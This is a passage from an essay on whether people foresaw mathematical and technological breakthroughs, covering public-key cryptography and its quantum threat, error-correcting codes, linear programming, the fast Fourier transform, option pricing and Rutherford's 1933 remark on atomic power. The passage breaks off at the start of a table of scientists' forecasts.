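All of this depends on papers that GCHQ kept secret for over twenty years. Campbell's *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reported in 1999 that historians were unhappy with the evidence because the agency had released only some of the papers, as web pages, and wouldn't provide copies of the originals. GCHQ has since published more of Ellis's work, as The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* describes. The best corroboration is an NSA memorandum of 15 October 1976, quoted by Bomgardner,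 which refers to Williamson's 1974 paper. The NSA is a close ally of GCHQ, but it wrote the memorandum long before anybody had a public claim to defend.

### Why GCHQ left it unused

Cocks told Chalkdust that the agency seriously considered using his method but decided, correctly in his view, that it was too expensive. It would have needed special hardware and would still have been very slow, which defeated the purpose of saving money on keys.

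Williamson was more optimistic about the technology in the surviving paper from the time, *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976). He estimated that two minicomputers could agree on 1,600 bits of key in about five minutes and that special equipment could easily reach the speed of a telegraph, and he concluded that existing technology was good enough. Five minutes was very slow if each bit of message needed its own bit of key. But 1,600 bits would also have been enough for sixteen key settings of 100 bits each, the use Ellis had named in 1970. The machines of the day were probably an obstacle to encrypting whole messages, but less of one to distributing keys.

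Williamson worried more about the mathematics. He wrote that he had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption", because he had no proof that his method was secure. He admitted that nobody had such a proof for ordinary ciphers either, but his doubts helped delay the write-up of the simpler version by nearly two years. Unlike an academic, who could have asked specialists anywhere in the world to attack the scheme, Williamson could ask only people with the right clearance. In his paper, he appealed for someone who knew more number theory.

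Authentication was another difficulty. If Alice receives a public key under Bob's name, she needs a way to check that it didn't come from an impostor. Cocks lists this among GCHQ's concerns and credits Diffie and Hellman's first paper of 1976 with showing how Ellis's idea could solve it. The solution is a digital signature, which Bob makes with his private key and anyone can check with his public one.

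GCHQ also misjudged who would want the method. Cocks recalls that hardly anyone outside governments had a professional interest in cryptography, and says, "I certainly did not foresee where technology would go in the future!" According to Singh, managers at first ruled out a patent because it would reveal the work and they doubted that anyone could patent an algorithm. When Diffie and Hellman applied for one, Williamson wanted to go public and block them, but his superiors overruled him. By the early 1980s, his superiors were starting to regret that decision. These accounts are recollections, but they are a little easier to believe because they are unflattering to the agency.

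LinuxSecurity's *GCHQ's Role In Advancing Public Key Cryptography For Online Security* summarises an interview with Ralph Benjamin, GCHQ's chief scientist at the time, and gives a diplomatic motive for the secrecy: disclosure would have revealed how closely the agency worked with the NSA. Campbell is harsher, and thinks Ellis and his colleagues never understood the significance of what they had. That seems unfair to Ellis, who saw a valuable use from the start, and to Williamson, who wanted to fight for the patent, though it fits their managers better.

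### What the NSA, the inventors and the internet firms expected

The NSA knew about the British work by October 1976. Its former director Bobby Inman claimed that the agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s, but Campbell found nothing to support this. Once the method was public, the agency expected it to matter chiefly as a threat. Bomgardner quotes a 1979 article in which the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler worried that better commercial encryption would make messages harder to intercept, and that outsiders would erode the agency's technical lead.

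The agency feared public-key cryptography before it used it. Schneier (1998) points out that the first military device with the method, the STU-III telephone, did not appear until the mid-1980s. Elsewhere in the American government, one of the country's leading designers of systems for verifying arms-control treaties told Campbell that he first read about digital signatures in *Scientific American*. He started work immediately, and by 1986 RSA was running in sealed American monitoring boxes around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

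The academic inventors had a much better idea of what the method was for. Diffie and Hellman opened their November 1976 paper by announcing a revolution in cryptography, and argued that cheap digital hardware would bring strong encryption to cash dispensers and computer terminals. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman began their 1978 journal article by describing the approaching era of electronic mail, in which people would need to keep messages private and sign them. Both groups made these forecasts in public while promoting their own work, but the forecasts were specific and came true.

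The inventors also acted on their expectations. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the three worked, applied for a patent on RSA in December 1977 and received it in 1983. By then Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had founded a company, RSA Data Security, which sold for $200 million in 1996. Founding a company is stronger evidence of their expectations than a patent, which costs little, but neither step shows that they expected a sum that large.

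Internet firms were the last to adopt number theory and needed the least technical foresight. Netscape, which made an early web browser, introduced its SSL protocol for secure connections in 1994, seventeen years after RSA. By then RSA had survived years of public attack, and computers had become fast enough to make it practical. Netscape had to foresee that people would want to send card numbers to shops they had never visited. Its position was closer to that of Bill Gates, who knew of a customer for an operating system someone else had written, than to that of Ellis or Cocks.

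### A new danger from Shor's algorithm

Everyone who used RSA was relying on factoring to stay hard, and RSA's inventors overestimated the difficulty. In 1977 *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, along with Rivest's estimate that factoring the number would take 40 quadrillion years. A team with about 600 volunteers factored it in 1994, using better algorithms and computers linked over the internet. Users could respond to such progress by switching to longer numbers.

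Longer numbers offer much less protection against an algorithm from the same year. Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved that a quantum computer could use it to factor large numbers efficiently. The algorithm exploits a pattern in remainders, which Bob's number, 55, can illustrate. When divided by 55, successive powers of 2 leave remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 9 and so on, until the twentieth power leaves 1 and the sequence repeats. Halfway through the cycle, 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 34. Since 34² leaves a remainder of 1, we know that 55 divides 34² − 1, which is 33 × 35. Bob's secret primes are 11, the largest number that divides both 33 and 55, and 5, the largest that divides both 35 and 55.

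Mathematicians already knew that finding the length of such a cycle is usually enough to factor a number. But the cycle for a 617-digit number is far too long for an ordinary computer to step through. A quantum computer can hold many powers in a single quantum state, then use a Fourier transform, the mathematical operation that picks out the frequencies in a sound, to find the cycle's length. A closely related algorithm breaks Diffie and Hellman's method, including the later version based on elliptic curves.

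Shor's result came as a surprise because earlier quantum algorithms had solved mostly artificial puzzles. It did not make anyone's messages readable, since no machine could run the algorithm on numbers of a useful size. Shor had changed expert opinion about whether an attack was possible, but nobody knew when one would come. By luck, a few alternatives were already available, such as Robert McEliece's 1978 scheme, based on error-correcting codes. Hardly anyone used it because its keys were so large. Cocks ended his 2008 talk with a challenge to find a convincing public-key algorithm that could resist quantum computers.

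### Replacements can fail too

New schemes carry their own danger because, in Cocks's words, "a hard mathematical problem does not guarantee a secure cryptosystem". Cryptographers had learned this early. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Hellman published a rival to RSA based on the knapsack problem. Given a list of numbers and a total, the task is to find which of the numbers add up to it. This is very hard in general but easy if each number is larger than the sum of all those before it. Merkle and Hellman built an easy list and disguised it by multiplying every entry by a secret number and taking remainders. In 1982 Shamir found a way to undo the disguise, which solved the particular lists used in the scheme without making the general problem any easier.

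Something similar happened forty years later. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for quantum-resistant schemes. One candidate, SIKE, used isogenies, a kind of map from one elliptic curve to another. The secret was a route through a large network of curves. The public key gave the curve at the end of that route and the positions of a few extra points that the other party needed.

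On 5 July 2022 NIST kept SIKE in the competition for further study. Before the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed that an attacker could use the extra points to recover the secret. They used a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 about joining two elliptic curves into a more complicated object. An attacker could guess one step of the route, use Kani's theorem to check the guess, and move on to the next. Running on a single processor core, their program took about an hour to break the smallest version of SIKE proposed for standardisation.

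The attack surprised SIKE's designers, including David Jao, who acknowledged that the mathematics had been in print for years and that someone could have noticed the weakness at any time. Christophe Petit had given a partial warning in 2017, when he used the extra points to attack some variants of the scheme, though not SIKE itself. Kani had no reason to think about cryptography. His theorem was pure mathematics that became useful 25 years later, much as Euler's had after two centuries.

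The organisations that might have relied on SIKE lost little, because they had hedged. NIST had chosen a scheme from a different area of mathematics as its main standard for exchanging keys. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real internet traffic in 2019, they combined it with an established elliptic-curve method, so an attacker would have needed to break both. If each of two schemes has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. However, a quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve method, so this kind of pairing adds protection against new mathematical attacks only until such a machine exists.

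### Preparing for a machine nobody has built

Estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to factor large numbers have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that factoring a 2,048-bit number (617 digits) would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week, assuming the same hardware error rate. In February 2026 researchers at the start-up Iceberg Quantum estimated that fewer than 100,000 qubits would be enough. Their design needs connections between distant qubits, which are harder to build on some kinds of hardware.

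Google's Willow chip of December 2024 had 105 qubits, so the gap is still large. But the twentyfold fall between 2019 and 2025 came entirely from theoretical improvements in algorithms and error correction, so someone who followed only the number of qubits in working machines would have missed it.

Governments and firms can prepare for quantum computers without knowing when they will arrive. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed adding the number of years that data must stay secret to the number of years it will take to replace the encryption. If a quantum computer that can break the encryption could arrive within that total, the data is already at risk, because an adversary can record messages today and decrypt them later. Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for ten years and replacing its systems takes seven. If such a computer has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year,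 the chance that it arrives within those seventeen years is 1 − 0.97¹⁷, or about 40%. The hospital should start now, even though the chance for next year is only 3%.

The NSA announced in August 2015 that it planned to move to quantum-resistant methods. NIST published its first three finished standards for such methods in August 2024, thirty years after Shor's result. In March 2025 it chose a backup scheme, based on different mathematics, in case the main one fails. A draft NIST plan from November 2024 would disallow RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2035. In March 2026 Google set itself a 2029 deadline for making the switch.

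## Error-correcting codes, fast algorithms and option pricing

Euler had no idea that his theorem about remainders would one day have a commercial use. By contrast, engineers working on error-correcting codes knew from 1948 what they wanted, who would pay for it and how large the improvement could be, yet they took 45 years to find it. Linear programming, the fast Fourier transform and option pricing also grew out of practical problems. In all four fields, we can ask whether people foresaw the need for an advance and, separately, whether they foresaw the advance itself.

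### Shannon's limit

Noise on a telephone line or radio link turns some 0s into 1s and some 1s into 0s. A simple defence is to send every bit three times and let the receiver take a majority vote, but this cuts the data rate by two-thirds. Before 1948, according to Guizzo (2004), in *Closing in on the Perfect Code*, engineers thought that fewer errors always required more power or more repetition. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved them wrong. He showed that a channel has a maximum rate for reliable transmission, in bits per second, of

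C = W log₂(1 + S/N),

where W is the bandwidth in hertz and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 29,900 bits per second. At any lower rate, some code makes errors as rare as the user likes. At any higher rate, no code can.

This theorem was itself a surprise. Robert Fano, a pioneer of the field, told Guizzo he couldn't think of anybody who could have guessed that such a theory existed. Shannon proved that a very long code chosen at random would almost certainly work, but he didn't provide a usable one. Science News reported that coding theorists liked to say almost all codes are good except the ones they know about. With a random code, a receiver would have to compare the noisy signal with every possible codeword, and for 1,000-bit codewords there could be 2¹⁰⁰⁰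 of them, or about 10³⁰¹.

Engineers measure the gap to Shannon's limit in decibels (dB), and every 3 dB doubles the power the transmitter needs. The gaps below come from *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) and are for error rates of one bit in 100,000 or better.

| Scheme | Gap to the limit | Power needed, relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 7.8 dB | 6.0 times |
| NASA's standard code from the 1970s | 2.5 dB | 1.8 times |
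| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.7 dB | 1.2 times |
| Improved Gallager code, simulated in 2001 | 0.04 dB | 1.01 times |

Shannon's limit also capped the gain from any future code. People in the 1980s could not predict when a better code would come, but they could calculate that it would save NASA at most about 44% of its transmitting power at the same data rate and bandwidth.

### Turbo codes

Many experts doubted that anyone would get close to the limit. At a workshop in Florida in April 1971, the coding theorist Ned Weldon gave a talk that people remember as "coding is dead". He showed a slide of rats that psychologists had confined in a pen, and compared them to his own isolated profession. Irwin Jacobs, who had co-founded the coding company Linkabit and would later co-found Qualcomm, stood up at the back with an integrated circuit in his hand and said it was the future of coding. Jacobs was right,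 since circuits became about a million times faster over the next 35 years. But Costello and Forney found no written record of the workshop, so the story depends on recollections, including a column that an engineer wrote some twenty years later.

By the late 1970s, according to Guizzo, some researchers had concluded that the search was hopeless. Muriel Médard, an engineer at MIT, told MIT News that proposed codes tended to hit a barrier called the computational cutoff rate, which in practice might be only halfway to Shannon's limit.

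Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux, who taught electronics in Brest, came to the problem from outside. Berrou designed circuits, and he was surprised that digital receivers didn't use feedback, which is routine in amplifiers. Their turbo code works like this:

1. The transmitter calculates a string of parity bits from the data. A parity bit records whether the number of 1s in some group of bits is odd or even.
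2. It shuffles the data and calculates a second string of parity bits from the shuffled version.
3. It sends the data and both strings.
4. At the other end, one decoder uses the data and the first string to give each bit a score, for example from −7 (almost certainly a 0) to +7 (almost certainly a 1).
5. Another decoder revises these scores with the help of the second string and passes its conclusions back.
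6. The decoders repeat the exchange, usually four to ten times, until they agree.

Each decoder solves a fairly small problem, so neither has to search through an enormous number of codewords. The shuffling gives the code some of the randomness that Shannon's proof relied on. Each decoder must also pass on only the information it has just derived. Otherwise the other decoder would get its own earlier estimates back, count them as new evidence, and assign them too much certainty.

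By Guizzo's figures, turbo codes cut the gap from about 3.5 dB to 0.5 dB, which halved the power needed. Costello and Forney find an improvement of only 1.6 dB over NASA's code, which would save about 31% of the power. Their comparison seems fairer, because NASA's code was already in use and took about as much computation to decode as turbo codes did. Either improvement was large in a field where a fraction of a decibel was valuable.

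When Berrou and Glavieux presented the code in Geneva in 1993, a common response was that they must have made a 3 dB error. The European Patent Office's *Claude Berrou* says many experts scoffed and stayed away from the talk, but Guizzo describes a packed auditorium with people standing by the door. The doubts weren't unreasonable, since the inventors were unknown in the field and had no theory to explain their result. Their paper also left out details that other engineers needed to reproduce it, as Divsalar and Pollara pointed out in *Turbo Codes for Deep-Space Communications* (1995) when they confirmed the claim for NASA. Several laboratories had already confirmed it within a year of the conference.

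A few specialists were close to the same idea. Gérard Battail, whose work inspired the two inventors, had long argued for random-like codes, and Joachim Hagenauer had proposed decoders that pass confidence scores to each other. At the same Geneva conference, John Lodge and colleagues presented a paper that also included the idea of passing on only new information. The breakthrough therefore surprised the few people working on this approach less than it surprised the profession as a whole.

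The inventors had known for two years. Their first simulations, in 1991, worked so well that Berrou worried every day about errors in the program. After confirming the results, they applied for patents. *Near Shannon Limit Error-Correcting Coding and Decoding*, by Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima, lists French patent application 9105279, whose first two digits give the year of filing. The filing is a dated private action, which is the best grade of evidence.

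France Télécom, the main sponsor of the work, owned the patents and shared part of the licensing income with the inventors and their institution. According to the European Patent Office, Qualcomm signed the first licence in 2003, more than 30 large companies eventually took one, and over 500 million third-generation phones used the codes. Asian firms could use them free because nobody had patented them in Asia. France Télécom paid for the research knowing that it could use a solution to the problem, but not what the solution would be.

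### Gallager's codes, thirty years early

Robert Gallager had found codes at least as good as turbo codes in his 1960 MIT doctoral thesis. They are called low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes because each parity bit covers only a few bits of the message. One parity bit might record whether the sum of bits 1, 2 and 4 is odd or even, and the next might do the same for bits 3, 4 and 6. If the receiver has reliable values for two bits in a group, it can work out the third, then use that bit in other groups.

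Gallager invented the best practical way to approach Shannon's limit, but the method needed far more computing power than anyone had in the 1960s. He told MIT News that he had "a little bit of an inkling" of how good the codes were, but also suspected that they might not be good at all. A long effort to settle the question gave no clear answer.

Slow computers don't fully explain the neglect. Costello and Forney find it hard to understand why coding theorists still ignored the codes in the early 1990s. Michael Tanner had published a forecast in 1981 that codes of this type suited large integrated circuits and "may well compete with current convolutional techniques in some applications". The forecast proved correct, but hardly anyone read it. David MacKay and Daniel Spielman, whose backgrounds were in physics and computer science, independently rediscovered the codes soon after the turbo breakthrough.

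Codex Corporation is a rare documented example of a firm that had the right technology several decades too soon. It was founded in 1962 around codes by Gallager and James Massey, and it never seriously considered building decoders for the LDPC codes. It sold hundreds of simpler decoders, but the business stayed small, and Codex left it in 1970. By the time LDPC codes became valuable, the patents had expired. Guizzo thinks this was perhaps the codes' biggest advantage over turbo codes, since manufacturers could use them without paying anyone.

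### Polar codes in 5G

Erdal Arıkan of Bilkent University in Turkey, a former student of Gallager's, published polar codes in 2008 and 2009. Their basic step turns two equally unreliable channels into one worse channel and one better one. Suppose a channel erases each bit with probability ½. Instead of sending two bits *a* and *b* directly, the transmitter sends *a* + *b* (keeping only the remainder after division by 2) and *b*. The receiver first tries to recover *a*, which fails with probability ¾ because both transmissions must arrive. Once the receiver knows *a*, it can recover *b* from either transmission, so this second step fails with probability ¼.

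Applying the step again gives four channels with failure probabilities of about 94%, 56%, 44% and 6%. After many rounds, nearly every channel is either almost perfect or almost useless, and the share of good ones approaches one half, which is Shannon's limit for this channel. The transmitter puts its data on the good channels and fixed, known bits on the bad ones.

Arıkan found a complete solution to Shannon's problem without looking for it. His doctoral dissertation was about the cutoff rate, the barrier that Médard described, and this remained the main theme of his research, according to MIT LIDS's *Erdal Arıkan*. The abstract of *On the origin of polar coding* explains that he first designed the method to raise the cutoff rate, as one component of a larger scheme.

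Polar codes were the first explicit codes with efficient encoding and decoding that provably reach Shannon's limit. This was a remarkable advance in theory but a smaller one in practice, because improved Gallager codes had come within 0.04 dB of the limit in simulations years earlier. Huawei (2018), the Chinese equipment maker, overstated the practical gain when it called polar codes the first to bring engineers up against the limit.

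Huawei says its interest in polar codes began in 2010, and in 2016 the standards body 3GPP chose them for the control channels of 5G mobile broadband. Phones use LDPC codes for the data itself. *Huawei Has Billions Riding on Claim to Be 5G Patents Powerhouse* (Morris, 2019) describes the split as a compromise between Western firms, which supported LDPC, and Chinese firms, which preferred polar codes. Huawei had built a strong patent position by then, but others also held relevant patents, including UC San Diego, which licensed one to Samsung.

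It is unclear how much Huawei has earned from polar codes. A source told Morris that Huawei would probably end up with 8% to 10% of the patents behind 5G, like any other big player. Huawei's account of its foresight comes from a press release at an awards ceremony, so it deserves some scepticism. But it is plausible, because the company only had to recognise the value of a published theorem and then spend years lobbying for the codes.

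### Karmarkar and linear programming

Linear programming means finding the cheapest or most profitable plan when costs and constraints are all proportional to the quantities. An airline might use it to assign crews, or a refinery to blend fuels. The constraints define a many-sided solid, and if there is a best plan, at least one corner will be optimal. With 50 quantities that can each range from 0 to 1, the solid can have 2⁵⁰ corners, about a million billion, so a computer can't check them all.

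The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves from corner to corner, improving the plan at each step. It is usually fast, but on some artificial problems it visits a huge number of corners. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that the ellipsoid method always runs in polynomial time, though it was too slow to replace the simplex method in practice. Specialists therefore knew five years in advance that a polynomial-time method was possible and that a practical one would be valuable.

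Narendra Karmarkar of Bell Labs announced his method in 1984. The method moves through the inside of the solid rather than along its edges. At each step it distorts the space to put the current point at the centre, where there is room for a long step in a good direction. It then reverses the distortion. Karmarkar proved an upper limit on running time that was lower than Khachiyan's by a factor of about *n*^2.5 for a problem with *n* variables, or about 100,000 for 100 variables.

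The proof was sound, but people disagreed about the method's speed in practice. *Karmarkar's Linear Programming Algorithm*, an article in an operations research journal, attributed much of the excitement to press reports that the method was 50 times faster than simplex on large problems. In November 1984 Ronald Graham, director of mathematical research at Bell Labs, called it a path-breaking result, although the method existed only in rough computer code. Bell Labs researchers later conceded part of the critics' case, writing in the abstract of *Use of the Cholesky Factorization in the Karmarkar Algorithm* that a general program for the original method took "prohibitively long" on very large problems. Better ways of handling the arithmetic fixed this, and the improved version solved some problems that the simplex method could not.

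Bell Labs belonged to AT&T, which needed the method for its own business and tested it on planning overseas transmission facilities, including those in the Pacific Basin. AT&T obtained a patent in 1988 and sold KORBX, a computer system built to run variants of the algorithm, for $8.9 million. The Pentagon was the first customer.

The patent was controversial because Philip Gill and others argued that, with suitable settings, Karmarkar's method was equivalent to a barrier method, a technique mathematicians had studied in the 1960s. In the Soviet Union, I. I. Dikin had published a simpler interior method in 1967, but without Karmarkar's guarantee. In an online discussion that included Saltzman (1991), *The Karmarkar Algorithm*, one participant wrote that he had heard of a patent case settled with a payment to AT&T.

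AT&T had the need, the inventor, the patent and a product, but most of the benefit probably went to others. Researchers improved both approaches because of the dispute, and commercial software now typically offers both. Airlines, manufacturers and software firms gained from faster planning whichever method they used.

### The fast Fourier transform

To take the Fourier transform of a signal, such as a recording of ground vibrations, a computer calculates the strength of *N* frequencies from *N* measurements. The direct method multiplies every measurement by a different factor for every frequency, so it takes about *N*² operations.

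The fast Fourier transform avoids repeated work. It separates the even-numbered measurements from the odd-numbered ones, transforms each half, and combines the results in about *N* operations. Each half-sized transform splits in the same way, down to single measurements. This takes log₂ *N* rounds of halving, with about *N* operations per round, for a total of about *N* log₂ *N* operations.

| Measurements (*N* = 2²⁰) | Direct method, *N*² | Fast method, *N* log₂ *N* |
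|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 1.1 trillion operations | 21 million operations |
| Time at a million operations per second | 12.7 days | 21 seconds |

The fast method needs about 52,000 times fewer operations, and the advantage grows with *N*. People had no theorem like Shannon's from which to learn in advance how large the gain could be.

James Cooley of IBM and John Tukey of Princeton published the method in 1965. The physicist Richard Garwin, also at IBM, had brought them together. At a meeting of President Kennedy's Science Advisory Committee, members discussed detecting Soviet nuclear tests with sensors around the Soviet border. Analysing the recordings would need a much faster Fourier transform, and Tukey had an idea for one. According to the University of Rhode Island, Garwin saw that it would be useful far beyond national security. He then found Cooley to program it. ETHW's *James W.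 Cooley* connects Garwin's interest with the SALT arms talks, but these began only in 1969, so the concern must have been a ban on nuclear tests.

Garwin's foresight is unusually impressive because he recognised the need, the solution and its wider uses before Cooley and Tukey published. By October 1967 McCowan was writing for the Pentagon's Nuclear Test Detection Office about Fourier methods for seismic data, in *Finite Fourier Transform Theory and Its Application to the Computation of Convolutions*. Cooley and Tukey apparently expected less. Versci's *The Story of the Fast Fourier Transform*, an informal source, claims that they ordered no reprints of their paper and were shocked by the number of requests.

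Cooley (1987) recalls in *The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm* that people at first thought the algorithm was entirely new, but the publicity led them to earlier versions going back to Gauss. Gauss worked out his version around 1805, probably to calculate asteroid orbits, and it appeared in print only after his death. Danielson and Lanczos used a similar doubling trick in 1942. Without electronic computers, few people had enough data for the method to matter much.

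IBM didn't patent the fast Fourier transform, so no owner collected royalties on it. Scientific instrument makers such as Nicolet adopted it early, and practically every industry that processes digital signals has since benefited. IBM probably gained indirectly, because the method gave its customers more reasons to use computers.

### Black, Scholes, Merton and Thorp

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price on or before a future date. Its value seems to depend on how likely the share is to rise, which investors disagree about. The French mathematician Louis Bachelier derived a formula for option values in 1900. Samuelson (1965), in *Rational Theory of Warrant Pricing*, noted that the formula works well for short-lived warrants but gives anomalous results for longer ones (a warrant is an option issued by the company itself). Economists in the 1960s produced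 several improved formulas, but each required assumptions about how fast the share price would grow and how to discount the payoff.

Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a solution in 1973, and Robert Merton published his own closely related analysis the same year. They realised that a trader can copy an option by holding the right number of shares and borrowing money. A simplified example, with no interest, shows why this removes the disagreement:

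1. A share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $90 next month. An option to buy it for $100 will then be worth either $20 or nothing.
2. A trader buys two-thirds of a share for $66.67 and borrows $60 of the cost, paying $6.67 herself.
3. If the share rises, her holding is worth $80. She repays $60 and has $20 left. If it falls, her holding is worth $60 and she has nothing left.
4. She has reproduced the option for $6.67, so the option must also cost $6.67. At any other price, someone could buy the cheaper version, sell the dearer one and make a riskless profit.

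An optimist who thinks the share has a 90% chance of rising would expect the option to pay $18, but its price should still be $6.67. The full theory applies this argument continuously, with the trader adjusting her holding as the share price moves. For a share price *S*, an exercise price *K*, an interest rate *r*, a time *T* and a volatility *σ*, which measures how much the share price fluctuates, the price of a call option on a share that pays no dividend is

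C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T), d₂ = d₁ − σ√T, and N gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the stated value. With a share price and an exercise price of $100, no interest, a volatility of 20% and one year to run, the option is worth $7.97. The share's expected growth doesn't appear anywhere in the formula.

Edward Thorp, a mathematician already famous for beating casinos at blackjack, says he was trading on the same formula several years earlier. Good evidence supports part of this claim. In 1967 he and Sheen Kassouf published *Beat the Market*, which explained how to profit from mispriced warrants by balancing them against shares. According to lecture slides from the Fields Institute, the book had only an empirical formula, but it introduced the idea of adjusting the hedge as prices move. Thorp then set the share's growth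 equal to the riskless interest rate in an existing type of formula, which produced the Black–Scholes result. He founded an investment fund in 1969 and, according to *The Masters Series* (2011), ran it until it closed in 1988.

A public, dated record shows that Thorp had the hedging strategy by 1967, and the fund's success shows that he could find mispriced securities. Neither proves that he had the exact formula, since his hedging could have been profitable with a rougher one. A dated worksheet or computer program from before 1973 would be stronger evidence. Even if Thorp's account is right, he lacked Black, Scholes and Merton's proof of why the price had to be what the formula gives. But he had a good reason to keep a profitable formula secret, since publishing it would soon have brought him competitors.

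Traders had also been pricing options fairly well without any of this theory. According to VoxEU, late nineteenth-century dealers used rules of thumb and apparently paid little attention to a share's expected return. Chambers's *Commodity Option Pricing Efficiency before Black, Scholes and Merton* finds that commodity options between the world wars were no more mispriced than modern ones. The theory may therefore have made pricing only slightly more accurate, but it added a systematic way to hedge, which let dealers sell many more options without betting on which way prices would go.

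MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and Its Worlds*, calls the derivatives market of 1970 tiny and puts the contracts outstanding in December 2002 at $165.6 trillion. That total measures the sums the contracts refer to, and the money at risk was far smaller. The formula does not account for all of this growth. The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973, at about the time the Black–Scholes paper appeared, so its founders must have planned it for other reasons. They foresaw demand for options and were lucky that a theory appeared that helped dealers meet it.

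### Foreseeing the need and foreseeing the solution

The need for better codes, faster linear programming and faster Fourier transforms was clear beforehand, and earlier work on all three problems shows that people were looking for solutions. The need was less clear for options, since hardly anyone in 1970 was asking for an options market worth trillions. Very few people foresaw the solutions, and even Gallager, who had one, couldn't tell how good it was. The history of RSA is similar. Ellis saw the need for a practical method three years before Cocks found one.

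Predicting a need is much easier than predicting a solution, and it deserves less credit. Almost any engineer in 1960 could have said that a faster algorithm would be useful, and could have said the same about hundreds of algorithms that nobody has ever found. A stated need helps a forecaster more when there is also a known limit on the possible gain, as in coding, or a proof that some solution exists, as in linear programming after 1979.

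In each field, most experts also overlooked an earlier solution or something close to one. The delay was about 160 years for Gauss's transform, 35 for Gallager's codes, 17 for Dikin's interior method and, if Thorp is right, about six for the option formula. These similarities are easier to see in hindsight, and Dikin's method lacked the guarantee that made Karmarkar's famous. Still, an expert might have predicted the next breakthrough better by rereading old papers with faster computers in mind than by asking colleagues what they expected.

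Several of the people and firms that profited noticed a solution early but had not predicted it. France Télécom had turbo codes two years before the Geneva conference, Huawei began working on polar codes six years before 3GPP adopted them, and Thorp was hedging warrants before the academic theory existed. They needed to understand the value of something that already existed, which takes less skill than predicting a theorem.

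These cases are unusual in mathematics, however. *The Dual Frontier* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) measured the distance between science and invention using 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. An article that a patent cites is one step away, an article cited by that article is two steps away, and so on. Of the articles with at least one citation, 80% connect to a patent, usually at a distance of two to four steps, and mathematics is among the fields farthest from patents. Berrou and Karmarkar, by contrast, patented their own results. A sample of such cases will exaggerate how often anyone foresees a use for new mathematics, because their inventors began with a use in mind. Kani's theorem on elliptic curves, which had no practical purpose for 25 years, is probably more typical.

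## Flight and nuclear energy: what inventors and experts said beforehand

People who argue that experts can't foresee breakthroughs often cite three remarks. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called atomic power "moonshine". In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", less than four years before he produced one. In 1901 Wilbur Wright supposedly said that people would not fly for fifty years.

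Yudkowsky uses all three in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, and so does the philosopher Toby Ord in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. Ord concludes that an eminent scientist's denial is a reason to doubt a technology, but not to "bet our lives against it". Michael Aird responds to both in *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020). He largely agrees with their conclusions but thinks the cases are less clear than either man suggests.

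### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Rutherford spoke on 11 September 1933 at a meeting of the British Association in Leicester, and the earliest reports of his words differ. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes *The Times* of the next day, in which he called bombarding atoms "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. The report in *Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), mentions only a warning that such expectations were "the merest moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a more careful version, limited to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. In New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) included no such qualification and reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

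The qualification matters because Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing. Physicists at the time split atoms by firing protons at them. In a 1936 lecture, Rutherford said that splitting a lithium nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts, but that only one proton in 100 million succeeded. With protons of a million electronvolts each, an experimenter would therefore use about six million times as much energy as the splitting released. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, gives a higher success rate of about one in a million, but even then the experimenter would use about 59,000 times as much energy as was released. Einstein compared the method to shooting in the dark at scarce birds.

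Rutherford long doubted atomic power. In 1914 he said that control of radioactive decay did not seem "at all promising", and *Pictures Electrons Speeding in Atom* (New York Times, 1923) reported in its headline that he saw no prospect of releasing the atom's energy quickly. He told a friend that he slept soundly because, if atomic disintegration were feasible, it should have happened long ago on such an old planet. But around 1930 he privately approached Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, to suggest that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence.

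Rutherford probably meant what he said about proton beams and was unsure about the rest. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, thinks he was deliberately hiding the prospect of a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared that the energy might come before people had learned to live in peace, a worry he had voiced in public in 1916. But in the 1936 lecture he told his audience that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could produce them in quantity with little energy. He would hardly have mentioned this if he had been trying to hide the route to a weapon.

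Ord argues that even if Rutherford was hiding something, the public couldn't trust a leading authority. Aird accepts this only for subjects such as weapons, where experts have a reason to conceal their beliefs. Experts have no such reason with most technologies.

### What other scientists expected

By 1933 scientists had been speculating publicly about atomic energy for thirty years. Badash and colleagues collected their forecasts, which differed widely.

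| Year | Speaker | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
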